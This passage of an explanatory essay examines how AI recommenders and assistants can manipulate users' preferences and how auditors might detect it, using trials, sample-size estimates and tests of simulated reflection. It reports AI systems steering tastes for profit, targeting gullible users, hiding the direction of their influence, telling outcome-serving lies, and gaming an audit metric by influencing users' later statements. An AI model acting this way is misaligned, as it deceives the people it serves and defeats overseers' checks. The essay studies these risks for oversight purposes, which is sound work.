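Ashton and Franklin criticize the random-feed penalty, path-specific objectives and counterfactual targets for ignoring meta-preferences, which are people's preferences about their own preferences. Some people welcome the changes a recommender causes. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms and wishes he liked them. A recommender that gradually gave him a taste for them would help him, while one that held his tastes fixed would leave him with a preference he wants to lose. Ana, too, may enjoy angry headlines but wish she didn't.

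Most people are happy to develop new tastes through their own experience but object when someone else engineers the change. Ashton and Franklin therefore suggest asking for consent beforehand, much as film ratings warn viewers about content. A recommender could also show a user what it has inferred, for instance that she likes 1970s musicals, and let her say whether this is right.

Consent of this kind requires a good forecast of how a recommendation will affect someone, and even the 2022 method offers this only in a simulation. A recommender might also change a person's meta-preferences first and then obtain sincere consent. Ashton and Franklin say that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, though a serious illness can change them. They leave open how easily a recommender could do so. The experiment in which a ten-minute chat shifted people's value priorities suggests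 that deeper attitudes can change too, at least briefly.

### Whether a person can direct and correct the change

Ammann judges a change in values by how it happened, not by whether the new values are better. A change is legitimate to the extent that the person directs it herself and can slow, stop or redirect it. For example, Daniel finds jazz boring but suspects that he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening until he loves it. Elsa comes to love jazz through a cult that venerates it and uses drugs and coercive persuasion on its members. They end up with the same taste, but only Daniel's change seems legitimate.

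Recommenders are harder to classify. Ammann discusses Finley, who becomes obsessed with jazz after watching a stream of recommended videos about it. Ammann regards this as a mixed case because nobody coerced Finley, but Finley never set out to like jazz and the platform may encourage compulsive viewing. In the essay on performative predictors, Ammann is stricter about firms with enough power over users to steer them towards profitable behaviour. Ammann calls the resulting changes illegitimate because the users play no active part and the ordering of content makes it harder for them to change course.

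This test can distinguish Bob's case from Diana's if Diana chose the trainer and can switch it off, and Bob never asked for conspiracy content. It works less well when a change removes the person's wish to correct it. Alice could go back to healthy eating at any time, but her assistant has removed the worry that would have made her try.

The test can also be too strict. One reader compared some changes to crossing a hanging bridge where it is dangerous to stop. A person might reasonably commit irreversibly to such a change if both her present self and her idealized self approved. Ammann sees the appeal but doubts that anyone has a single idealized self, or that people could find out what it would accept. Ammann would rather insist on legitimacy and miss some good changes than risk much worse ones.

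### Five limits on influence

*Constructive Alignment* proposes that a system should serve people's wellbeing within five constraints:

- Inner coherence limits conflict between a person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values.
- Reflective endorsement limits how much she would object to the whole course of events, judged by her preferences at the end.
- Bounded influence limits how far and how fast the system moves her preferences away from a baseline.
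- Epistemic integrity requires that her factual errors do not, on average, grow.
- Empowerment requires the system to keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants.

Some of these would permit manipulation if a designer used them alone. Alice's assistant increases her inner coherence by ending the conflict between her appetite and her worries about health, and she endorses the result. Much therefore depends on bounded influence, which has two parts:

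Σₜ d(E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀]) ≤ B, and d ≤ δ at every step

Here π₀ is the baseline policy, d measures the distance between the preferences expected under the two policies, B is the total budget, and δ is the largest gap allowed at any step.

The formula counts a gap for as long as it lasts. If the assistant moves Ana from 5 to 6 and keeps her there while the baseline stays at 5, counting the gap monthly uses up 12 points in a year. A lasting improvement therefore uses up many more points than a brief disturbance. The formula also compares averages. If the assistant is equally likely to move Ana to 2 or to 8, her expected position is 5, and a designer who uses only that number to describe her preferences will record no influence. Comparing the whole range of outcomes would fix this.

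The paper leaves the baseline, the distance measure and the tolerances open, because choosing them involves value judgments. It offers a way to state those judgments precisely enough for others to dispute them.

### Doubts about defining manipulation

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2026 that manipulation may have no definition robust enough to build into an AI. He says the ordinary concept depends on an intuition about free will. People say someone manipulated Ana when her choice seems to come from that person's will instead of her own. But all her choices have earlier causes, many of them involving other people. She also has no settled wishes for the distant future that an AI could leave alone, because she is still working them out. Her objection to manipulation is partly a preference about how that process should go.

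Byrnes also rejects comparing a person's values with what they would have been if the AI had done nothing, because true information can change what someone wants. A researcher who had suggested this comparison replied that it should cover only basic values. For example, telling Ana that a shop is closed changes her plans but not her values. But the researcher also worries that an AI could warp his values by telling him a series of facts, so truthfulness isn't enough to separate good influence from bad.

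An AI that had no preference about what people ended up believing would avoid the problem, but Byrnes thinks it would explain difficult ideas poorly, because a good explainer notices confusion and works to clear it up. One commenter observed that a sincere conspiracy theorist does this too.

Other commenters were less pessimistic. One argued that judging some cases requires no theory of free will, such as when an AI predictably gives someone false beliefs to advance its own aims. Another thought that people could draw the line satisfactorily case by case. Carroll and colleagues express a similar hope, since people often help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves. Byrnes's doubts seem less serious for rules that people interpret and enforce than for a powerful system that optimizes against a written definition, because such a system may find whatever the definition leaves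 out.

### Company rules and the EU AI Act

Legislators and AI companies have written rules against manipulation without settling how to define it. Article 5 of the EU AI Act, in force since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if three conditions are met. The techniques must aim to materially distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. They must lead someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made. They must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation.

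The words "would not otherwise have made" raise the baseline problem in law. The focus on harmful decisions also leaves a gap, because a slow change in Ana's taste for angry stories might never lead to a single decision that a court could call significantly harmful.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, rules out techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass a person's rational agency. It permits appeals to emotion only when they are accurate and relevant. It also treats influence that Claude would not be comfortable disclosing as a sign that something has gone wrong. It evaluates users' reliance on Claude by whether they would endorse it on reflection, which is an idealized standard. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec forbid the assistant from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda, for example through psychological manipulation, hiding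 relevant facts or selective emphasis.

These documents describe how a model should behave, but training may still reward other behavior. A disclosure test would flag the chatbot in Hong Kong that hid which way it was pushing people's moral judgments, but probably not the "thinking partners" in the US experiment, which shifted people's values without a hidden aim.

### Which defences carry over to idealized values

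A path-specific objective could treat Ana's reflection as the delicate part of the world, so that the assistant gained nothing by steering it. The developer would then need a default course for the reflection. There is at least a fact about how people's tastes change without the assistant, but someone has to choose a default order of arguments and a stopping point for her reflection, and that choice can decide what she concludes. It is also doubtful that the reflection is stable, since an order that nobody chose for its effect can still determine her conclusion.

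The forecasting method works poorly for idealized values because it learns from records of users' past choices, and nobody has records of people completing the long reflection that defines those values. Constrained real-time reward would be even worse, because the assistant could not help Ana reflect if doing so changed her mind.

ParetoUD adapts more easily. Carroll and colleagues note that designers could add a version of the person that she will never become. An idealized Ana could then have a veto alongside the others. This limits the damage from a skewed model of the idealized Ana. If the assistant wrongly concluded that she loved outrage, that version would no longer veto showing it to her, but the calm Ana's veto would still stand. A skewed model could still lead to a veto of a change that would have been good for her, and the extra veto would make inaction even more likely.

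Ammann's test also applies to reflection if Ana does the reflecting herself. She can ask for the other side of an argument, take a break or start again with a different assistant. If a computer simulates her reflection, the real Ana can't do any of this while the simulation runs. The simulated Ana will object to being steered only if the model correctly predicts that the real Ana would.

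## Which target makes manipulation easier to detect

Suppose a regulator asks an outside auditor to examine two news assistants. The first targets Ana's actual preferences, which it learns from what she clicks, rates and asks for. The second targets her idealized values and relies on a model of what she would want on reflection. Both now show her mostly angry stories, which are cheap to supply, and each company says its assistant is doing what its target requires.

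The auditor has to establish three things separately: whether what Ana wants or the model of her reflection has changed, whether the assistant caused the change, and whether the change was illegitimate, for example because it bypassed her judgement. The auditor may be able to tell from logs that her taste for angry stories grew, but not why. A trial may show that the assistant caused the change, but this could still be legitimate if it did so by giving her accurate reports of a scandal that she had good reason to be angry about.

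### Comparing people with and without the system

To check the actual-preference assistant for manipulation, the auditor can ask users what they want before they start using it and again some months later. People's answers also change without manipulation, so the auditor needs to know how much change is normal. *PRISM-X* (2026) offers a rough guide. It showed 530 people the descriptions of ideal AI behaviour they had written about 22 months earlier, and 92% agreed that the old answer still represented their preferences. This result may understate how much preferences change, because it is easy to agree with one's own words. Preferences about news may also be less stable than preferences about AI.

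An auditor can get a better baseline by randomly assigning some people to go without the system. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, had 4,088 US adults talk to one of six AI models. Three quarters discussed policy proposals, and the rest, the control group, discussed travel. Opinions on the policies became slightly more spread out among people who had discussed them. This change was statistically significant, but the difference from the control group was not (p = 0.07). Without a control group, an auditor might have blamed the policy conversations for a change that would have happened anyway.

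Random assignment doesn't show what the system did to cause a change, so the auditor also needs to examine what it shows people. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) describes a way to do this using accounts run by AI agents. The accounts follow the same rules but differ in something the platform can see, such as stated age, so differences in what they receive show how the platform responds to it. An auditor of Ana's assistant could make some accounts seem lonely or easily upset and check whether they get more angry stories. This would reveal unequal treatment but not how the stories affect real readers.

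Later regret can reveal harm that doesn't show up in ratings, as it did in the conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied. People regret some of their choices even without an assistant, so the auditor should compare the rate of regret among people who used one with the rate among people who didn't.

### How many people a trial needs

A trial can miss a real effect if it is too small. Suppose the auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting a real shift and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. For two groups of equal size, the standard approximation is:

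People per group ≈ 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Here d is the average shift in standard deviations, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% false-alarm rate in a two-sided test, and 0.84 corresponds to the 80% chance of detection. The auditor needs about 98 people per group to detect a shift of 0.4 standard deviations. A shift this large is realistic, because the ten-minute chats that Rahman and colleagues tested shifted people's value priorities by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations.

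Now suppose the assistant shifts 2% of users by a full standard deviation and leaves everyone else alone, much as some trained chatbots singled out gullible users. The average shift is only 0.02 standard deviations, so the auditor needs about 39,000 people per group to detect it reliably. A large platform could run such a trial, but outside researchers rarely can. The seven-week experiment on X's feed had 4,965 participants. With that many people split into two equal groups, an auditor could reliably detect an average shift of about 0.08. To produce that average, a susceptible 2% would each have to move by four standard deviations.

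Measuring people beforehand reduces the required sample sizes. If people's first and second answers have a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for the first cuts the sample sizes by 64%, from 98 to about 35 and from 39,000 to about 14,000. Most auditors still couldn't recruit a sample of 14,000.

Identifying the susceptible users helps far more. If everyone in the trial is susceptible, the average shift is a full standard deviation and 16 people per group are enough, though the auditor would have to screen about 1,600 people to find those 32. Even if only half of those selected are susceptible, the trial needs just 63 people per group. Sharma and colleagues found that signs such as vulnerability were generally associated with a higher risk of distortion and more evidence of actual harm, so an auditor could start with users who show them. But the assistant may be responding to a clue the auditor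 hasn't thought of.

Averages can also hide large changes in opposite directions. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) examined three large deliberative polls, in which citizens answer questions before and after structured discussions. Participants often changed places relative to one another instead of all moving the same way. An auditor should therefore also compare how far individuals moved in each group.

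### Testing a model of someone's reflection

An auditor of the idealized-value assistant has no record of Ana's completed reflection to compare with the assistant's model. But if the assistant simulates her reflection, the auditor can rerun the simulation with one thing changed. The auditor can't do this with the real Ana, because she would remember what she heard the first time.

The auditor can start by changing the order of the arguments. If the simulated Ana ends at 2 on the scale of angry stories with one order and at 8 with another, the company has to explain why it chose the order that led to 8. Ten arguments have more than 3.6 million possible orders, so the auditor would test a random sample.

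The auditor can also change who appears to be making an argument. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) gave simulated Korean citizens an argument against their current position. When the argument was labeled as one the citizen had made earlier, between 81% and 93% switched sides, depending on the model. Fewer switched when it was attributed to another participant than when it had no label. A company could exploit this by adding statements to the record of what the simulated Ana has said, so an auditor should check that the simulation produced every statement in that record.

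Publishing the arguments would let critics look for false claims and omissions. Someone might notice that the company left out the compromise of a weekly digest, add it and run the simulation again. But the attention and justice arguments are both fair, so if the company used only those, critics would find no fault with either, even if it had chosen their order for profit. A company that tried twenty procedures and published the most profitable one could also have a transcript with no visible faults. To rule this out, it would have to publish the discarded runs too, or commit to a procedure before seeing any results.

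Another test is to ask models from other companies to predict Ana's conclusion. If they predict 4 or 5 and her assistant predicts 8, the assistant's reward may have skewed its estimate, since the other companies don't profit from what she reads there. If they also predict 8, the assistant may be right, or all the models may have made the same mistake.

### Why agreement between runs isn't accuracy

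Each run of the simulation gives an estimate with three parts:

Estimate = true answer + shared bias + run-to-run noise

The bias, which may come from the model overestimating how much people value anger, is the same in every run, but the noise differs. If the auditor subtracts one run's estimate from another's, the true answer and the bias both cancel, leaving only the difference in noise. Repeating the simulation therefore lets the auditor estimate the noise but not the bias.

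Suppose Ana would really end at 5, the shared bias is +2, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The expected squared error of one run is 2² + 1² = 5. Averaging 100 runs reduces it to 2² + 1²/100 = 4.01, and more runs cannot bring it below 4. The company would report an average close to 7 with a 95% margin of error of about 0.2, a range that looks precise but excludes the true answer of 5.

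Reordering the arguments can reveal some bias. If every run puts the justice argument first, all the runs share the effect of that order, so comparing them won't reveal it. When the auditor varies the order, the effect shows up as a difference between runs. This works only for causes of bias that the auditor thinks to vary.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) measured how large a shared bias can be. Fifteen models gave rough estimates of 529 quantities with known answers, producing about 2.5 million replies. Combining thirty answers from the same model typically reduced the error by only 1.7%. Without shared bias, it would have reduced the error by 74% to 79%. Letting copies of a model discuss their answers cut the spread of answers within a team by 93% but didn't reduce the error they shared.

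These were fairly small models estimating quantities, and a stronger model might be less biased when it predicts people's values. But the researchers could measure the bias only because they knew the right answers. Nobody knows the right answers for Ana's idealized values, and the formula may not even have a "true answer" until someone chooses a reflection procedure.

Using different models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. If their errors are also about equally large, averaging the three is worth about 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77), or 1.2 independent forecasters. The correlation probably exaggerates the bias the models share, because some events surprise everyone. Two forecasters who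 sensibly give an event a 60% chance will both be off by 40 points when it happens.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) avoids part of this problem by examining questions that two models both got wrong. The models often gave the same wrong answer, and more accurate models did so more often. These are older models, but the pattern gives little reason to expect greater capability alone to make errors more independent. Hewitt and colleagues found that six models from different companies influenced people's opinions in very similar ways. Other companies' models are therefore better at exposing a bias that comes from one company's reward than a bias that comes from training that is similar across companies.

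Even a result that barely depends on the starting point can be wrong. Jang and colleagues ran discussions among six simulated citizens who began all on one side, evenly split, or all on the other. On six of seven policy questions, all three kinds of group ended with similar views. But on five of the seven, the real population's opinion in surveys lay outside the range where the simulated groups ended. An auditor who saw only that the groups ended up agreeing could easily take this as a sign that the simulation had found what people would conclude. The comparison with surveys is imperfect because the respondents hadn't deliberated, and their views might have changed if they had.

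### Checking predictions against real reflection

To test for shared bias, the auditor needs evidence from outside the simulation. The company could record its predictions of what certain people will say after a short reflection. After asking those people to reflect, the auditor could compare their answers with the predictions.

An auditor should test the company's predictions mainly on people who reflect without the assistant, because an assistant that guides people's reflection could make those predictions come true. The seven-minute trial by Li and colleagues offers a suitable design. People in its written group reflected alone on their current view, what they knew and what they only assumed, and how someone who disagreed might reason. If the company's predictions were accurate only for people who talked to the assistant, that would suggest the assistant had steered them.

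The predictions also have to be more accurate than a guess that no one changes. Only 23% of people in the written group changed their rating of the policy during the seven minutes, so that guess would have been right 77% of the time. The auditor should therefore check whether the company can predict who changes and in which direction.

Jang and colleagues ran a similar test using a real deliberative poll. In 2017, a panel of South Korean citizens considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Among those who chose a side, 59.3% favoured resuming before a three-day discussion and 59.2% afterwards. The researchers used survey records to create 498 simulated citizens with each of six AI models, gave them summaries of both sides, and had them discuss the question. The simulated citizens' support for resuming moved by up to 18 points during the discussion and ended between 31% and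 49%. All six models therefore predicted a majority for halting construction, and a forecast of no change would have been more accurate than any of them.

The researchers also ran a version in which the simulated citizens couldn't see what anyone else said. Its final results differed by at most 9 points from those of the version with discussion, so much of the movement didn't come from hearing other people's arguments. An auditor who found the discussion transcripts thoughtful might still have learned little from them about how the panel would respond.

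This test was difficult for the models because each simulated citizen had only five facts about the real respondent, such as age and occupation, and the real session included experts whom people could question. An assistant with a year of Ana's conversations might predict her much better. The totals also can't show how many real participants switched sides in opposite directions, because those changes cancel out.

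A company that passes a seven-minute test has shown that it can predict seven minutes of reflection, but its prediction errors could grow over a longer process. Checking each small step against real people, as in stepwise idealization, would provide evidence about longer periods, but checking a year of reflection would take a year.

### When satisfied users hide the problem

So far, the actual-preference assistant looks easier to audit, but the most useful tests involve comparisons that its target doesn't require. Suppose that in January, after thinking about it for a week, Ana writes that she wants to read at level 3 on the scale of angry stories. By December she reads at level 8 and gives the assistant top ratings. This meets the target whether the assistant informed or manipulated her.

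If the target is Ana's idealized values, the company has a reason to record what she said in January and investigate the five-point gap. She may have learned something during the year, so the gap doesn't prove manipulation. But the auditor can now show her the old statement, explain how the assistant chose her stories, and ask which view she stands by.

Such alarms would often be false. Suppose that an assistant has manipulated 2% of users into abandoning an old statement, and that 8% of the rest have stopped endorsing theirs for ordinary reasons, roughly the share in *PRISM-X* who didn't agree with theirs. Among 100,000 users, the alarm would flag 2,000 who had been manipulated and about 7,840 who hadn't, so only about one flagged user in five would be a real case. That is still much better than picking users at random, and it could supply the susceptible group that makes a small trial possible.

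The alarm works only if the standard predates the influence and stays outside the assistant's control. If the company keeps updating its model of the idealized Ana from her recent behaviour, the model's answer may also be 8 by December, and the gap will disappear. Ana should also write her statement without the assistant's help, because people often fail to notice when a conversation has shifted their values. It is safest for the auditor to keep a dated copy. A company with an actual-preference target could agree to this too, although its objective gives it no reason to.

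### What behaviour leaves open

The case for auditing actual preferences also depends on being able to tell what they are. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't settle this. They describe a person with a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns her wants into choices. Her policy π is what she would do in every situation:

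p(R) = π

For any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two. Suppose Ana always opens the angry headline when she has a choice. At least three explanations fit:

| What Ana wants | How she chooses | What she opens |
|---|---|---|
| Angry stories | She picks what she wants most | The angry headline |
| To avoid angry stories | She picks what she wants least | The angry headline |
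| Nothing in particular | She picks the angry headline whatever she wants | The angry headline |

More data can't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what Ana would do in every situation. Choosing the simplest explanation, which Armstrong and Mindermann define as the one the shortest computer program can produce, doesn't help either, because extreme explanations like these are among the simplest. Reversing both what Ana wants and how she chooses also gives an explanation of about the same length that fits equally well. A sensible account, in which she usually picks what she wants but has a weakness for outrage, probably takes a longer program, because it must specify when the weakness applies and how strong it is.

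The same problem affects evidence of manipulation. Suppose Ana chose calm stories before she had the assistant and chooses angry ones now. Armstrong and Mindermann show that two accounts can fit such a history. In one, the assistant changed what she wants and she is pursuing it rationally. In the other, she wants what she always did, but the assistant has overridden her choices. They propose defining an override as putting someone in a situation where her choices serve her wants badly. But applying this definition requires knowing what she wants, and they point out that it would also count failing to make her perfectly rational as an override.

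Actual preferences therefore also rest on assumptions that behaviour can't test, such as that people usually choose what they want and mean what they say. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and argue that people must share many of them because they often agree about each other's motives. Tan and colleagues add that people often construct a preference from their reasons and values when they need one. A questionnaire given before a trial may therefore help form the preferences it measures, so the control group should answer it too.

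This narrows the gap between the two targets but doesn't close it. An auditor can show that Ana's clicks changed, and that the assistant caused the change, without deciding what the clicks mean. An auditor of idealized values needs assumptions about what her words and choices mean, how she should reflect, and when she should stop.

### Deciding whether a change was legitimate

A randomized trial can't show whether a change was legitimate, because that depends on a standard someone has to choose, such as whether the person could direct and correct the change. Hewitt and colleagues propose using deliberative polls as the standard. In these polls, a representative group of citizens receives balanced material, discusses the issue in small groups and can question competing experts. If a chatbot moves opinions in the same direction as the deliberation did, its influence is more likely to be acceptable.

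They tested this on 65 proposals from four earlier polls. Average opinion changes after the chatbot conversations were positively associated with those after deliberation, but changes among people who had only discussed travel were not. Unlike the original polls, however, the chatbot conversations did not bring Republicans and Democrats closer together. Hewitt and colleagues suggest sycophancy as one possible reason, since a chatbot is more likely than other people to tell someone what they want to hear.

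This gives an auditor something to measure, but a chatbot could match the results of deliberation and still use manipulative methods. It could also differ from them for a good reason, such as providing a fact that the poll's briefing left out. Hewitt and colleagues therefore recommend investigating each large difference, and are especially worried by those that benefit the company behind the model. For Ana's assistant, an auditor would pay most attention to shifts that make her more profitable to the company.

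Auditors can detect and attribute manipulation more reliably when it targets actual preferences, at least when the effect is widespread or they can find the people affected. With a simulation of a person's reflection, auditors can identify exactly which input changed the result but can't tell which result was right. An idealized standard is most useful for judging whether a change is legitimate, because it can count against a change that the user now welcomes, but auditors have to trust the estimate of that standard.

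### Targets with parts that outsiders can check

Some proposals avoid relying entirely on either target. Kazeev and Phan want developers to train AI for competence within three limits, and they suggest an outside check for each part:

- For competence, reviewers would look at results they had agreed to measure in advance, such as whether a business plan produced a viable business.
- For accuracy, they would use forecasting scores and tests of whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right.
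- For honesty, they would check whether the confidence a model expresses still matches its internal probabilities when someone rewords the question.
- For lawfulness, they would ask whether the system helps people evade rules that should apply to everyone equally.

These checks would catch some manipulation even if no one knew what Ana wants now or would want on reflection. Kazeev and Phan discuss lies that help the listener. Exaggerating how well a treatment works may persuade a patient to keep taking it, so a system that developers reward only for good outcomes could learn to lie. If honesty is a fixed limit, the lie is a violation however much it helps. A system following coherent extrapolated volition might tell the same lie if it concluded that idealized humanity would approve, and an auditor would then have to dispute that conclusion.

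The checks are weaker against selective use of true information. Kazeev and Phan let a system choose its framing, emphasis and timing, much as an honest doctor does. Ana's assistant could therefore present the justice argument first and move her to 8. Kazeev and Phan's definition of honesty forbids strategic omissions that win approval, but comparing a model's stated confidence with its internal probabilities wouldn't reveal what it had left out. The limits make sense as a minimum, but an assistant could meet them and still steer its users considerably.

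Tan and colleagues would instead hold each AI system to standards for its social role, negotiated by the people it affects. A news assistant, for example, might have to present opposing arguments together and disclose how it ranks stories. An auditor could check its outputs and records for both. This would limit some of the steering that Kazeev and Phan's checks miss, but the parties would first have to agree on the standards, and a company could still look for steering methods that the standards don't mention.

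Outsiders could also check the influence limit in *Constructive Alignment*, which suggests measuring the gap from the baseline with standard distances between probability distributions. One is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. An auditor could estimate this from a randomized trial. But if the assistant shifts 2% of users by one standard deviation in the same direction, the distance for the whole population is only 0.02 standard deviations, so a company could meet a strict overall limit while greatly changing a minority of users. The auditor can't apply the limit exactly to one person either, because nobody can observe how Ana would have developed without the assistant. The best available compromise is to set separate limits for groups of users, including those who seem vulnerable.

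A company could combine these ideas by serving people's present wishes within such limits, while an auditor keeps their earlier reflective statements and uses them only to check for manipulation. The company would have to keep this check out of training. If it rewarded the assistant for a small gap between Ana's present wants and her reflective statement, the assistant could gain by influencing her next statement. Hewitt and colleagues similarly advise developers not to optimize for their benchmark.
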